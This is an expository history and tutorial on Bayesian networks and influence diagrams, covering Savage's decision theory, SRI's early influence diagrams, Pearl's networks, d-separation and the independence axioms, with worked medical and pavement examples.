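# Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as models of causal structure

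## States, acts, probabilities and graphs: the background

A Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between variables, with a small table of probabilities for each variable. The arrows and tables can be used to calculate the probability of any combination of values without listing all the combinations. An influence diagram adds a decision-maker's options and the worth of the possible results, so it can also be used to find a best choice. Howard and Matheson (2005), who pioneered influence diagrams, date them to the mid-1970s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term "Bayesian network" in 1985.

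People who draw Bayesian networks and influence diagrams often intend the arrows to represent causes. This practice is older than both kinds of diagram. The geneticist Sewall Wright was already drawing causal arrows in the 1920s, in the method of path analysis. But the probability theory of a Bayesian network does not require a causal reading, and people have long disputed how much causal meaning the arrows can have. Following that dispute requires a little probability, a little graph vocabulary and one idea from decision theory.

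### Probability and graphs

The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, gives the example of a householder woken by a burglar alarm. The alarm goes off in 95% of attempted burglaries and on 1% of nights without one, and the chance of an attempt on any given night is one in ten thousand. Bayes's rule, which turns P(alarm | burglary) into P(burglary | alarm), gives a probability of about 0.94% that there has been an attempt, nearly a hundred times the starting figure.

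An installer could look up the 95% probability that the alarm sounds given a burglary, and that figure stays the same if crime in the neighbourhood rises. The 0.94% probability of a burglary given that the alarm sounds changes with the crime rate. So people tend to know the probability of a symptom given its cause, and to need the probability of the cause given the symptom.

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same holds for anyone who already knows the third. In symbols, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

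$$P(x \mid y, z) = P(x \mid z)$$

for every combination of values in which y and z can occur together. Pearl's illustration has five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The season is some guide to slipperiness. But someone who knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from the date.

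Extra knowledge can also make independent variables dependent. In Pearl's story, rain and the sprinkler are independent within a single season because the householder sets the sprinkler in advance. But once someone sees that the pavement is wet, ruling out rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

Conditional independence is symmetric. If Y is irrelevant to X given Z, then X is irrelevant to Y given Z. Much of the difficulty in inferring causes from probabilities arises because causation lacks this symmetry.

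A graph here is a set of variables with arrows between some of them. In the pavement graph, arrows run from the season to rain and to the sprinkler, from each of those to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness. A *parent* of a variable is any variable with an arrow straight into it, so wetness has two parents, rain and the sprinkler. A *descendant* of a variable is any variable that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards, so slipperiness is a descendant of the season. A *path* is an unbroken run of arrows, followed in either direction, that repeats no variable. Rain to wetness to sprinkler is a path, though its second step goes against the arrow. A graph is *acyclic* if following the arrows forwards never leads back to the starting point.

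These definitions do not specify what an arrow means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) interprets an arrow from Y to Z as "Y is a direct cause of Z". Pearl's chapter begins with a weaker interpretation. It puts the variables in some order and draws arrows into each one from the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the remaining earlier ones irrelevant to it. This procedure does not refer to causes, although Pearl admits that causal intuition guided him when he drew the graph for the pavement example.

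### Acts, states and consequences

The decision theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) built the theory of choice under uncertainty from a few basic concepts. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person choosing. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

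In Savage's example, a cook is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
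| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Every cell of the table holds exactly one consequence, because the act and the state together fully determine what happens. The cook is therefore uncertain only about which column describes the true state.

Savage's decision table assumes that each act has a definite consequence in each state. This seems too strong, because a cook might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage's reply is to divide the states further. Combining the two possible conditions of the egg with the two possible answers to the culinary question gives four states, and each act has a definite consequence in each of them. He handles later choices by dividing the acts. If a ruined omelet would raise the question of what to eat instead, then "break into bowl" is really several acts, one of which is "break into bowl, and in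 case of disaster have toast". Savage therefore treats choosing a whole policy, a rule that specifies a choice for everything the person may have observed by then, as a single decision. States and acts can always be divided in this way, but doing so makes the table bigger.

How much bigger one can count. The computer scientist David Heckerman and the decision analyst Ross Shachter, who later worked out how to recover such states inside a graph, do so in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). Take a smoker who can continue or quit, and who will or will not get lung cancer. A state has to settle the result of each act, so there are four:

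- cancer if the smoker continues, none after quitting
- no cancer either way
- cancer either way
- no cancer if the smoker continues, cancer after quitting

A state assigns one of $c$ consequences to each of $a$ acts, so a problem has at most $c^a$ states. This bound is often very loose. Savage's omelet problem, with three acts and six consequences, could have $6^3 = 216$ states, but he needs only two.

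In *States of nature and the nature of states*, the economist Edi Karni (2017) constructs states from acts and the consequences each act could have. In Savage's omelet example, breaking the egg into the bowl has two possible consequences, and so does breaking it into the saucer. Throwing it away unopened has only one, a five-egg omelet and no way of telling whether the lost egg was good. These combine to give four states, two of which have the same egg turning out good in one container and rotten in the other. A cook who trusts both inspections can rule those two out, which leaves Savage's original states, good and rotten.

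Nobody can observe a state of this kind in full. Karni's example is a patient who has surgery at one hospital and can never find out how the same operation would have gone at another. Similarly, the smoker who quits can never find out what would have happened had she kept smoking. The egg is unusual because one can check its state by looking, so it makes Savage's notion seem more down-to-earth than it is. Here "Savage state" means the full notion, a description of the world that fixes what would follow from each available act. The economist Burkhard Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (2016), adds the standard condition that the choice of act must not affect which state obtains.

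Given probabilities for the states and a number u, the *utility*, for how good each consequence is, the expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of the state that produces it:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, u(a(s))$$

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and lists its main challenges as infinite value, goods that cannot easily be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Most of the literature on influence diagrams assumes the rule without defending it.

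The statistician Philip Dawid, in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), does the calculation without states, using only the probability of each outcome if one were to take a given act. For the smoker, that means two numbers, the chance of cancer after continuing and the chance after quitting. Probabilities for the four Savage states determine these two numbers, but many different weightings of the states give the same pair. The list of Savage states therefore contains more than the smoker needs to choose. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra information is useful knowledge or idle metaphysics.

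### Tables and trees

Savage knew that the scheme could not be carried very far by hand. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to choose one policy for a whole life by considering every possible state, and he thought that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess was beyond human powers if one took the principle literally. He advised working with small worlds that leave out most distinctions, but he had no general rule for choosing them.

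Any table of probabilities grows in the same way. A *joint configuration* is one value for every variable in a model, and n two-valued variables have 2ⁿ of them. Ten variables give 1,024 and fifty give more than 10¹⁵. A joint configuration describes one thing that may happen, such as "continues, and gets cancer", whereas a Savage state covers both acts, such as "would get cancer by continuing and not by quitting". The smoking example happens to have four of each.

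Analysts used decision trees for small problems. In a tree, a square marks a choice, a circle marks the point where an uncertain quantity is revealed, and each path from root to tip is a complete scenario ending in a payoff. In the memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) describes adopting trees at Harvard Business School because many of the students were bright but had little mathematics. The standard tree had four steps: choose an experiment, see its result, choose a final act, and learn the truth. Colleagues called Raiffa "Mr. Decision Tree". By the mid-1960s the physician William Schwartz was making ward rounds with a hand calculator and almost drawing trees for the students who followed.

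Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, works through a small medical example. A disease causes a pathological state, which causes a symptom. The physician sees only whether the patient has the symptom, then decides whether to treat. Each of the four variables has two values, so the decision tree has sixteen paths. Solving the tree means working back from the tips, averaging the utilities at each chance node (circle) and keeping the better branch at each decision node (square), a procedure that Raiffa called "averaging out and folding back". For a patient with the symptom, the expected utility is 5.76 with treatment and 5.60 without. For a patient without the symptom, it is 4.42 with treatment and 8.98 without. The best policy is therefore to treat patients who have the symptom and no others.

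Trees are good at representing choices and events that arise only in some scenarios, because each needs a branch only where it arises. But even Shenoy's toy example needs preparation. The tree has to follow the order in which the physician learns things, symptom first and disease last, so it requires the probability of disease given symptom. As with the burglar alarm, the known probabilities run the other way. Shenoy counts 30 arithmetic operations to reverse them by brute force, and only 29 to solve the tree afterwards. A tree with fifty variables would be too large to draw.

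The Oxford lecture notes *Conditional Independence* present conditional independence as the main tool for making statistical models computable, because it lets a large distribution be split into small pieces that can be evaluated separately. In Shenoy's example, the disease and the symptom are independent given the pathological state. A graph can record this independence, which the tree has no way to show.

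### A patient, a test and a treatment

A second medical example, with a treatment decision and a set of past records, illustrates causal structure. A patient's condition C is severe or mild. Treatment T is given or withheld, the patient recovers or does not (R), and a test X is positive or negative.

| Condition C | Probability | Share treated in past records | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated | Test X positive |
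|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Recovery has a utility of 100 and treatment reduces utility by 12, so a treated patient's utility is 88 with recovery and −12 without it. The doctors in the records evidently had some idea of how ill each patient was, since they treated severe cases four times as often as mild ones. They did not use the test, so the test result is independent of both treatment and recovery given the condition.

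Four two-valued variables have sixteen joint configurations, and a full table would need fifteen separate probabilities, because all sixteen sum to one. Here nine are enough: one for the condition, two for treatment, four for recovery and two for the test. The probability that a patient in the records was a severe case, had the treatment, recovered and would test positive is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216, and the same kind of multiplication gives the other fifteen.

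In the records, treatment is a chance variable. It has frequencies like any other, and the present decision-maker does not choose it. For a doctor with a new patient, treatment is a decision variable because the doctor sets its value. Dawid holds that such a variable has no probability distribution. A doctor who sees the test result before deciding has four possible policies: treat everyone, treat no one, treat only after a positive result, or treat only after a negative one.

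People who use the records may also ask quite different kinds of questions. An auditor may ask how often the treated patients recovered. A hospital may ask how many patients would recover if it treated all of them. A patient who recovered after treatment may ask whether they would have recovered anyway. Heckerman and Shachter warn about moving from the first question to the second, since a correlation between smoking and lung cancer does not by itself show that quitting would change anything for a smoker. The third question is about Savage states, which no record shows in full.

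The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal models says such models can be used to answer all three kinds of question, but the models it describes include more than a graph and its probability tables. The field also hasn't settled on one language for these questions. *Causal Inference* (2025) still lists three major frameworks: potential outcomes, which give each patient one result per treatment; structural equations; and directed acyclic graphs. Which causal questions can be answered from a graph of variables, and what must be added to it to answer the rest?

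## The first influence diagrams, 1972 to 1984

The decision analysts who drew the first influence diagrams were trying to make decision trees smaller. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, and some of their largest problems came from American intelligence and defence agencies.

### Too many scenarios for a tree

In 1973 SRI's analysts were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The aim was to measure the value of the agency's information and so help decide whether to spend more on gathering it. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that the region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree. They first thought of the influence diagram as a way to get to a smaller tree that needed fewer probabilities. The diagram also turned out to help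 analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other.

The Gulf project had at least one forerunner, a 1972 SRI pilot study of how to allocate intelligence resources, which the *Comment* lists in its references as "The trials and tribulations of the tribnian situation". The first paper from the Gulf project was classified. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, credit Allen Miller with inventing the notation and Ronald Howard with the name.

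The name "influence diagram" appears in an unclassified document by November 1974. *Software Development for Decision Analysis* (Miller, 1974), a progress report to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, cites an internal memo from the previous month called "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams". Coalescence means merging the parts of a decision tree that repeat each other. Miller considered it the key to large problems, and gave the example of a process that continues indefinitely, with each step depending only on the one before. The tree for such a process is infinitely large, but merging the repeated parts makes the process fairly easy to analyse.

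To merge branches safely, an analyst has to know which variables depend on which. In 1974, SRI's researchers had no general theory of independence and were still listing the possible relationships case by case. They had found that three variables can be statistically related in 18 different ways.

The DARPA contract led to a longer report in 1976, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice. In *Decision Structuring Aid*, a report for the Navy, Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues (1977) still called the decision tree the tool that analysts used most often to structure a problem.

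Howard and Matheson wrote the founding text, "Influence Diagrams", as a technical report in 1981, and a 1984 collection included it. No journal printed it until 2005, when *Decision Analysis* did so because readers had had trouble finding the 1981 report (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). In the abstract of *Influence Diagrams* (2005), Howard and Matheson promise a description that computers can process and that people "in all walks of life" can understand.

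### The parts of a diagram

An influence diagram is an acyclic directed graph with up to four types of node.

| Node | Usual shape | What the analyst supplies | In the patient example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | oval | probabilities for each setting of its parents | condition C, test X, recovery R |
| Decision | rectangle | a list of options | treatment T |
| Deterministic | double oval | a formula that fixes its value from its parents | none needed; a bill set by the treatment would be one |
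| Value | diamond | a utility for each setting of its parents | 100 for recovery, minus 12 for treatment |

A deterministic variable can still be uncertain. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter gives the example of a contest in which two coin spins determine the prize. Someone who missed one of the spins may have to guess the prize, even though anyone who saw both would know it.

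The meaning of an arrow depends on the node it points to. An arrow into a chance node, or relevance arrow, means that the variable's probabilities may differ with the parent's value, so it requires a table of probabilities. An arrow into a decision node, or information arc, means that the decision-maker will know the parent's value when choosing. It requires no numbers but determines which policies are possible. Arrows into deterministic and value nodes show the inputs to a formula.

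An influence diagram with several decisions also needs the *no-forgetting* rule, under which the decision-maker remembers all earlier choices and everything known when making them. Bielza and colleagues use the example of an oil prospector who decides whether to pay for a seismic test, sees the result and then decides whether to drill. Arrows run from the test decision to the seismic result and from the result to the drilling decision. Because of the rule, the diagram does not need an arrow from the test decision to the drilling decision. The rule requires the decisions to come in a definite order, so the graph must contain a directed path through all of them.

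No-forgetting is a reasonable assumption for one prospector, but not for a hospital where the night shift never sees what the day shift saw. *Representing and solving decision problems with limited information* (2001) drops the assumption for cases like this, including teams and decision-makers with limited memory.

An analyst can fill in a diagram in stages, which Howard and Matheson called the levels of relation, function and number. For the patient's utility, the analyst first states, at the level of relation, that it depends on recovery and treatment. At the level of function, they give the rule for calculating it, which is to score recovery and subtract a penalty for treatment. At the level of number, they set the score at 100 and the penalty at 12. They specify a chance variable in similar stages, with conditional probabilities instead of a formula. Working in stages lets a physician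 with no interest in probability object to the arrows before anyone works out the numbers.

### The patient as a diagram and as a tree

The influence diagram for the patient has six arrows. One runs from condition C to test X, because severe cases test positive more often. An information arc runs from X to treatment T, because the doctor sees the result before choosing the treatment. C and T each have an arrow to recovery R, and R and T each have an arrow to the utility.

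The diagram has no arrow from C to T because the doctor cannot see the condition directly. It has none from X to R because, once the condition and treatment are known, the test result gives no further information about recovery. In a graph of the past records, the arrow into T would come from C instead of X, because those doctors chose the treatment based on the patient's condition rather than the test.

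The matching decision tree has to follow the order in which the doctor learns things: test result, treatment, condition, recovery. As in Shenoy's example, the known probabilities are those of the test result given the condition, but the tree requires the probability of a severe condition given the test result.

Witte, Lucchese and Vinkhuijzen (2015), in *Influence Diagrams, their Evaluation and their Applications*, state the general condition for this. A diagram does not translate directly into a tree when an unobserved variable influences something before a decision and something after it. The patient's condition does exactly that, since it affects the test result before treatment and recovery after it. The remedy is to reverse the arrow from C to X by Bayes's theorem:

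$$P(X{=}\text{positive}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

$$P(\text{severe} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82 \qquad P(\text{severe} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 0.11$$

The arrow now runs from X to C, and the tree can be drawn. It has sixteen paths and thirteen chance forks (one for the test, four for the condition and eight for recovery). Each fork needs a probability.

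Only seven of those thirteen probabilities are different. A treated patient with a severe condition has a 0.6 chance of recovery whether the test was positive or negative, and the utilities at the tips are also the same. The two recovery forks are therefore identical, and an analyst can merge them. The same is true for the other three combinations of treatment and condition, so eight recovery forks become four. This merging is Miller's coalescence, and it is possible because there is no arrow from X to R. The influence diagram needs only the seven probabilities in the original table from the start: one for the condition, two for the test and four for recovery.

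### What an arrow meant

The reversal also shows why the arrows between chance variables could not stand for causes. The original arrow ran in the causal direction, from the patient's condition to the test result, and the reversal made it run from the result to the condition. Both versions give the same probability to every combination of condition and result, so both are correct by the rules of the notation, even though a positive test does not make people ill.

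"Influence" was therefore an unfortunate word, and Howard moved away from it. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* cites his 1990 paper "From influence to relevance to knowledge". Causal knowledge still helped people to draw the diagrams. Shachter observes that it is usually more natural to build a network from causes to effects, but a diagram built in another order can be just as valid.

The analyst makes definite claims in a diagram by leaving arrows out. An arrow, even as a statement about relevance, means only that two variables may be dependent. Suppose that in Shachter's contest both coins are fair and the player wins if they match. Arrows run from both spins to the prize, yet seeing one spin alone leaves the chance of winning at one half.

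Leaving out an arrow that should be there can be expensive. For years, according to Shachter, the accepted model of bidding for contracts contained a hidden assumption that a company which knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the contract's value from its rivals' bids. But a company that wins an auction learns that every other bidder thought the contract was worth less. Oil companies overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before three analysts found the mistake in 1971. A graph would have shown this assumption as a missing arrow, which anyone could have questioned.

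The arrow from treatment to recovery in the patient diagram fits this account less neatly. Bayes's theorem can reverse the arrow between condition and test because both variables have probabilities. It cannot reverse the treatment arrow, because the doctor chooses the treatment and that choice has no probability in the diagram. The arrow's figures are the chances of recovery if the doctor treats and if the doctor does not. These figures are already close to a claim about what treatment does, even though the official definition of the arrow is only about relevance.

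As early as 1974, SRI's analysts had noticed a problem with predicting an outcome that depends on a decision. Suppose someone offers to tell the doctor, before the treatment decision, whether the patient will recover. There may be no single answer, because the patient might recover with treatment and not without it. Miller reports the group's conclusion that an uncertain quantity that depends on a decision needs more than one random variable to represent it. Recovery would become two variables, recovery if treated and recovery if untreated, whose values together make up a Savage state for the treatment decision. The idea of what would have happened otherwise thus came up within a year or so of the first influence diagram, as a technical problem about the value of information. The ordinary diagram could not represent it because it had only one node for recovery.

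### A disputed legacy

When *Decision Analysis* reprinted the 1981 text, it also invited several people to assess the text's influence, and they disagreed. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, names four features that make graphs useful for reasoning: they break probabilities into modules, there are systematic methods for building them, they make independencies explicit, and they allow efficient inference. Pearl argues that the original influence diagrams lacked a formal basis for these features and so had "only mild influence" on research into automated reasoning. That research focused instead on Bayesian networks, which he and others defined by these features.

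Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, sees a "substantial impact" on AI research, some of it indirect. Horvitz calls the diagrams a "landmark contribution" and says that AI researchers used them both to study causal reasoning and to build automated decision systems. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, describe their invention as ubiquitous. Most of these writers had some stake in how the diagrams' influence was judged. Pearl was a founder of the rival approach, and Horvitz was editing an issue meant to honour the original work. The writers also disagree partly because they have different fields in mind. Boutilier is mainly concerned with decision-making under uncertainty, where a notation for choices and utilities matters most. Pearl is mainly concerned with automated reasoning, which often doesn't need to represent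 choices or utilities.

Outside AI, adoption of influence diagrams was mixed. Bielza and colleagues report that one professional analyst found them almost as indispensable as a laptop, but that people in medicine adopted them slowly and mostly kept using decision trees. They also relay Pearl's explanation that econometricians and social scientists lacked interest because they wanted to estimate probabilities from data, whereas SRI's analysts got theirs by asking experts, and because they already had path diagrams for that purpose.

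Pearl's formal complaint is weakest on modularity. Shachter traces the idea of multiplying one small table per variable to Sewall Wright and the statistician I. J. Good, and says that the 1976 SRI report and Howard and Matheson's text were the first to describe it fully. Pearl's complaint is stronger on inference, because analysts at first solved an influence diagram by turning it back into a tree, and methods that worked directly on the graph came later.

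He is also right about independence. The SRI rules specify what each variable depends on when its parents are known, but they do not provide a quick test for arbitrary questions, such as whether two distant variables in a graph of fifty are independent given some third set. Researchers in AI, who had little contact with the decision analysts in the early 1980s, developed such a test, called d-separation.

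## Bayesian networks and their implicit state space, 1982 to 1990

### From expert rules to probabilities

Pearl and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, arrived at d-separation while looking for something better than expert systems. These programs, the main application of AI around 1980, imitated an expert such as a doctor or geologist by following hundreds of if-then rules that programmers had gathered from the expert over weeks of interviews. Pearl (2016), in *Engines of Evidence*, recalls that the rules did not combine properly. Adding new rules meant undoing old ones, and a change in hospital procedure could mean rewriting the whole system. He thought the programmers should have modelled the disease rather than the doctor.

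The rules also needed numbers for their strength, and designers invented their own arithmetic for combining these numbers because they thought probability theory was unworkable. In August 1982, Pearl called this belief a myth in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*. The belief had some basis, because the textbook approach starts from the full table of joint configurations, which soon becomes too large to store. Finding the probability of a single variable also requires adding up half the table.

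Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, looked to human reasoning for an alternative to the joint-distribution table. A doctor can quickly say how likely a disease is to lead to a certain complication, but hesitates over the probability of a long conjunction of facts. Someone who won't put a number on a relationship can often still say whether one thing bears on another. Pearl concluded that human knowledge is made of small local probabilities and judgements of relevance, rather than entries in what Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, called a "giant joint-distribution table". He offered these as everyday observations and ran no experiments. But the networks can be built even if he was wrong about the mind, as long as experts can supply such judgements when asked.

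Reasoning also had to work in both directions. In *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry written in 1997, Pearl (2011) traces the networks to work on reading in the late 1970s. A reader uses the letters to guess the word and the sense of the sentence to guess the letters. An if-then rule from symptom to disease allows inference only in that direction, whereas probability theory also allows inference from disease to symptom.

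### One judgement per variable

A Bayesian network is an acyclic directed graph over chance variables, with a probability table for each variable given its parents. What makes the small tables sufficient is a rule of probability that holds for any variables in any order, the chain rule:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

By itself this saves nothing, because the last factor needs a number for every combination of all the other variables. The saving comes from one judgement of independence per variable. For each variable the expert picks out some of the earlier ones, its parents, such that anyone who knows the parents' values learns nothing more from the other earlier variables. Writing paᵢ for the values of the parents of variable i, the judgement is

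$$P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

and substituting it into the chain rule gives the factorisation that defines the network:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

If the variables in the patient records are ordered as condition C, treatment T, recovery R and test X, the chain rule factors their joint probability into P(c) P(t | c) P(r | c, t) P(x | c, t, r), which needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers. The first three factors can't be simplified, because treatment depends on the condition and recovery depends on both. But the test result depends only on the condition, so P(x | c, t, r) reduces to P(x | c), which needs two numbers instead of eight and brings the total to nine. The graph has arrows from C to T, from C to R, from T to R and from C to X.

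Pearl's 1986 article also shows that tables built in this way, one for each variable given its parents, never contradict each other. Together they always define exactly one distribution, even if the expert's numbers are inaccurate. Other ways of dividing up the knowledge lack this guarantee. For example, an expert might describe three voters two at a time and report that each pair always disagrees on a yes-or-no question. Each report is possible on its own, but no three voters can satisfy all three. If the expert describes only two of the pairs, many distributions will usually fit, and some questions will have no answer.

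The size of the graph depends heavily on the order of the variables, however. If an analyst takes the patient's variables in the order test, recovery, treatment, condition, each variable depends on all the earlier ones, so the graph has six arrows and needs all fifteen numbers. Pearl gives a more extreme example, a detector that goes off if any of n independent coins lands heads. If the detector comes last, the graph has only one arrow from each coin, but if it comes first, every pair of variables needs an arrow, which for ten coins makes 55 arrows instead of ten.

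People tend to agree about which things are directly related, even though the mathematics allows the variables to be put in any order. Pearl explained this agreement by proposing that people all use the same order, from causes to effects. He called the graph a "causal network" only when people perceive its relationships as causal. He wrote that the direction of the arrows is, in general, mainly a computational convenience.

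### The implicit state space

Thirty two-valued variables have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 joint configurations. If no variable has more than three parents, each variable's probability table needs at most eight numbers, one for each combination of its parents' values. The whole network therefore needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

Those 240 numbers determine the probability of each of the billion configurations. A configuration's probability is the product of one entry from each of the thirty tables. Nobody has to list the configurations, because the variables and their possible values already determine them, and each probability can be computed when it is needed. The set of all joint configurations is therefore an *implicit state space*. A decision tree makes much the same set explicit, branch by branch, which is why the trees grew too large for SRI's analysts.

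The saving depends on variables having few parents. A variable with ten two-valued parents needs 1,024 numbers. Pearl's remedy was a small set of standard patterns. In a "noisy OR", for example, each cause has its own chance of producing the effect, independently of the others, so ten causes need about ten numbers. This independence is an extra assumption, and it can be wrong, as with two drugs that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

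### Reading independence off the graph

The expert makes one independence judgement per variable, but these judgements imply many others, which can be found with a test called d-separation. Two variables are independent, given the variables already known, if those known variables block every path between them. A path can pass through a variable in three ways.

| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
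|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet pavement → slipping | open | blocked |
| Fork | treatment ← condition → test | open | blocked |
| Collider | rain → wet pavement ← broken pipe | blocked | open |

In the chain, as in Pearl's pavement example, anyone who knows whether the pavement is wet can ignore the rain.

In the patient records, the fork is severe illness leading to both treatment and a positive result. This is why the doctors treated 69% of the patients with a positive result and 27% of those with a negative one, even though they never used the test. Among severe cases alone, they treated 80% whatever the result. Chains and forks therefore imply the same independences, so graphs that differ only in this way are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that independences alone are not enough to distinguish them.

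The collider works the other way round. Suppose that rain has probability 0.2, that a broken pipe has probability 0.1, that the two are independent, and that either is certain to wet the pavement, which nothing else can do. The pavement stays dry with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it is wet with probability 0.28. Then

$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{wet})=\frac{0.2}{0.28}\approx 0.71$$

Now someone discovers that the pipe is broken. The broken pipe would have wet the pavement with or without rain, so the wet pavement is no longer evidence of rain, and the probability of rain drops back to 0.2. If the pipe is intact, the probability of rain rises to 1. As with rain and the sprinkler, seeing the wet pavement makes two independent causes dependent. In a 1988 workshop paper, *On the Logic of Causal Models*, Geiger and Pearl (2013) describe this as one cause "explaining away" the evidence for the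 other. The causes also become dependent if someone sees only a consequence of the wet pavement, such as a passer-by who has slipped.

Colliders are the reason to use arrows even in a graph with no causal meaning. In a graph of plain lines, the natural rule makes two variables independent given Z if every route between them passes through Z. Rain and the pipe are independent, but become dependent once we know the pavement is wet. A graph of plain lines would need a line between them to show this dependence, and could then no longer show that they were independent before.

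In a whole graph, a path is *active* given a set of known variables Z if every collider on the path is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and no other variable on the path is in Z. Z *d-separates* X from Y if no path between them is active given Z. The "d" stands for "directional".

Shachter has an example in which a single path closes, opens and closes again. A guest at a friend's house starts sneezing, which may mean a cold or an allergy to cats. The path from the furniture to the cold runs

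scratched furniture ← cat → allergy → sneezing ← cold

Before the guest sneezes, the collider at sneezing blocks the path between scratches on the sofa and a cold, so noticing the scratches doesn't change the probability of a cold. After the sneeze the path is active, so noticing the scratches makes a cold less likely. If the cat then walks in, the path closes again at the fork, because the scratches mattered only as evidence of a cat.

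Checking every path by hand is slow in a large graph, but a computer can avoid this with Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm of 1998. The algorithm explores the graph as if a ball were bouncing through it, passing through some variables and rebounding from others, and takes time proportional to the size of the network. The graph also shows which variables, once known, make all the others irrelevant to a given one: its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For rain in the pavement graph, these are the season, the wetness of the pavement and the sprinkler.

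### Why the test works

D-separation is defined on graphs, so it takes a proof to connect it to conditional independence, which is defined on probability distributions. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), also from the 1988 workshop, starts from four properties of independence that the statistician Dawid set out in 1979. I(X, Z, Y) means "X is independent of Y given Z", where the letters stand for disjoint sets of variables, and YW means the union of Y and W.

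| Axiom | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | I(X, Z, Y) implies I(Y, Z, X) | If Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y |
| Decomposition | I(X, Z, YW) implies I(X, Z, Y) | If two facts together are irrelevant, each is irrelevant alone |
| Weak union | I(X, Z, YW) implies I(X, ZY, W) | Learning one of these irrelevant facts does not make the other relevant |
| Contraction | I(X, Z, Y) and I(X, ZY, W) imply I(X, Z, YW) | If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant once Y is known, then both together are irrelevant |

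Any relation that satisfies these four axioms is a *semi-graphoid*. Probabilistic independence is one, and so is a kind of dependency that database designers use. If no joint configuration has probability zero, probabilistic independence also satisfies a fifth axiom, *intersection*: I(X, ZY, W) and I(X, ZW, Y) imply I(X, Z, YW). Intersection can fail when some probabilities are zero. If three witnesses record the same coin toss in their notebooks, the first notebook is independent of the second given the third, and of the third given the second, but it is not independent of the two together.

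With these axioms one can derive new independences from the expert's list without using any numerical probabilities. The list for the patient records has one substantial entry, I(X, C, TR), which means that the test is independent of treatment and recovery given the condition. Weak union turns it into I(X, CR, T). If we know how ill a patient was and whether the patient recovered, the test result gives no further information about whether the doctors treated the patient. D-separation gives the same answer, since both paths from T to X pass through C, which is known and is not a collider on either path.

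Three theorems cover the general case. Verma proved the first two in 1986, and the third is Geiger and Pearl's main result.

- *Soundness*: every independence found by d-separation holds in every distribution that satisfies the expert's list.
- *Closure*: the independences found by d-separation are exactly those that follow from the list by the four axioms.
- *Completeness*: every independence that holds in all distributions satisfying the list can be found by d-separation.

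Verma and Pearl prove soundness by adding the variables one at a time. Suppose the test gives only true independences for a graph of k − 1 variables, and add a last variable, n. The expert's list gains one judgement, that n is independent of the earlier variables given its parents. If a separation does not mention n, it already held in the smaller graph, because adding arrows cannot close a path. If n is among the known variables, every arrow at n points into it, so knowing n can only open paths, and the two sets were already separated without it. If n is on one side of the separation, the independence follows from the new judgement and the four axioms. Since the theorem is trivial for one variable, it holds for any number.

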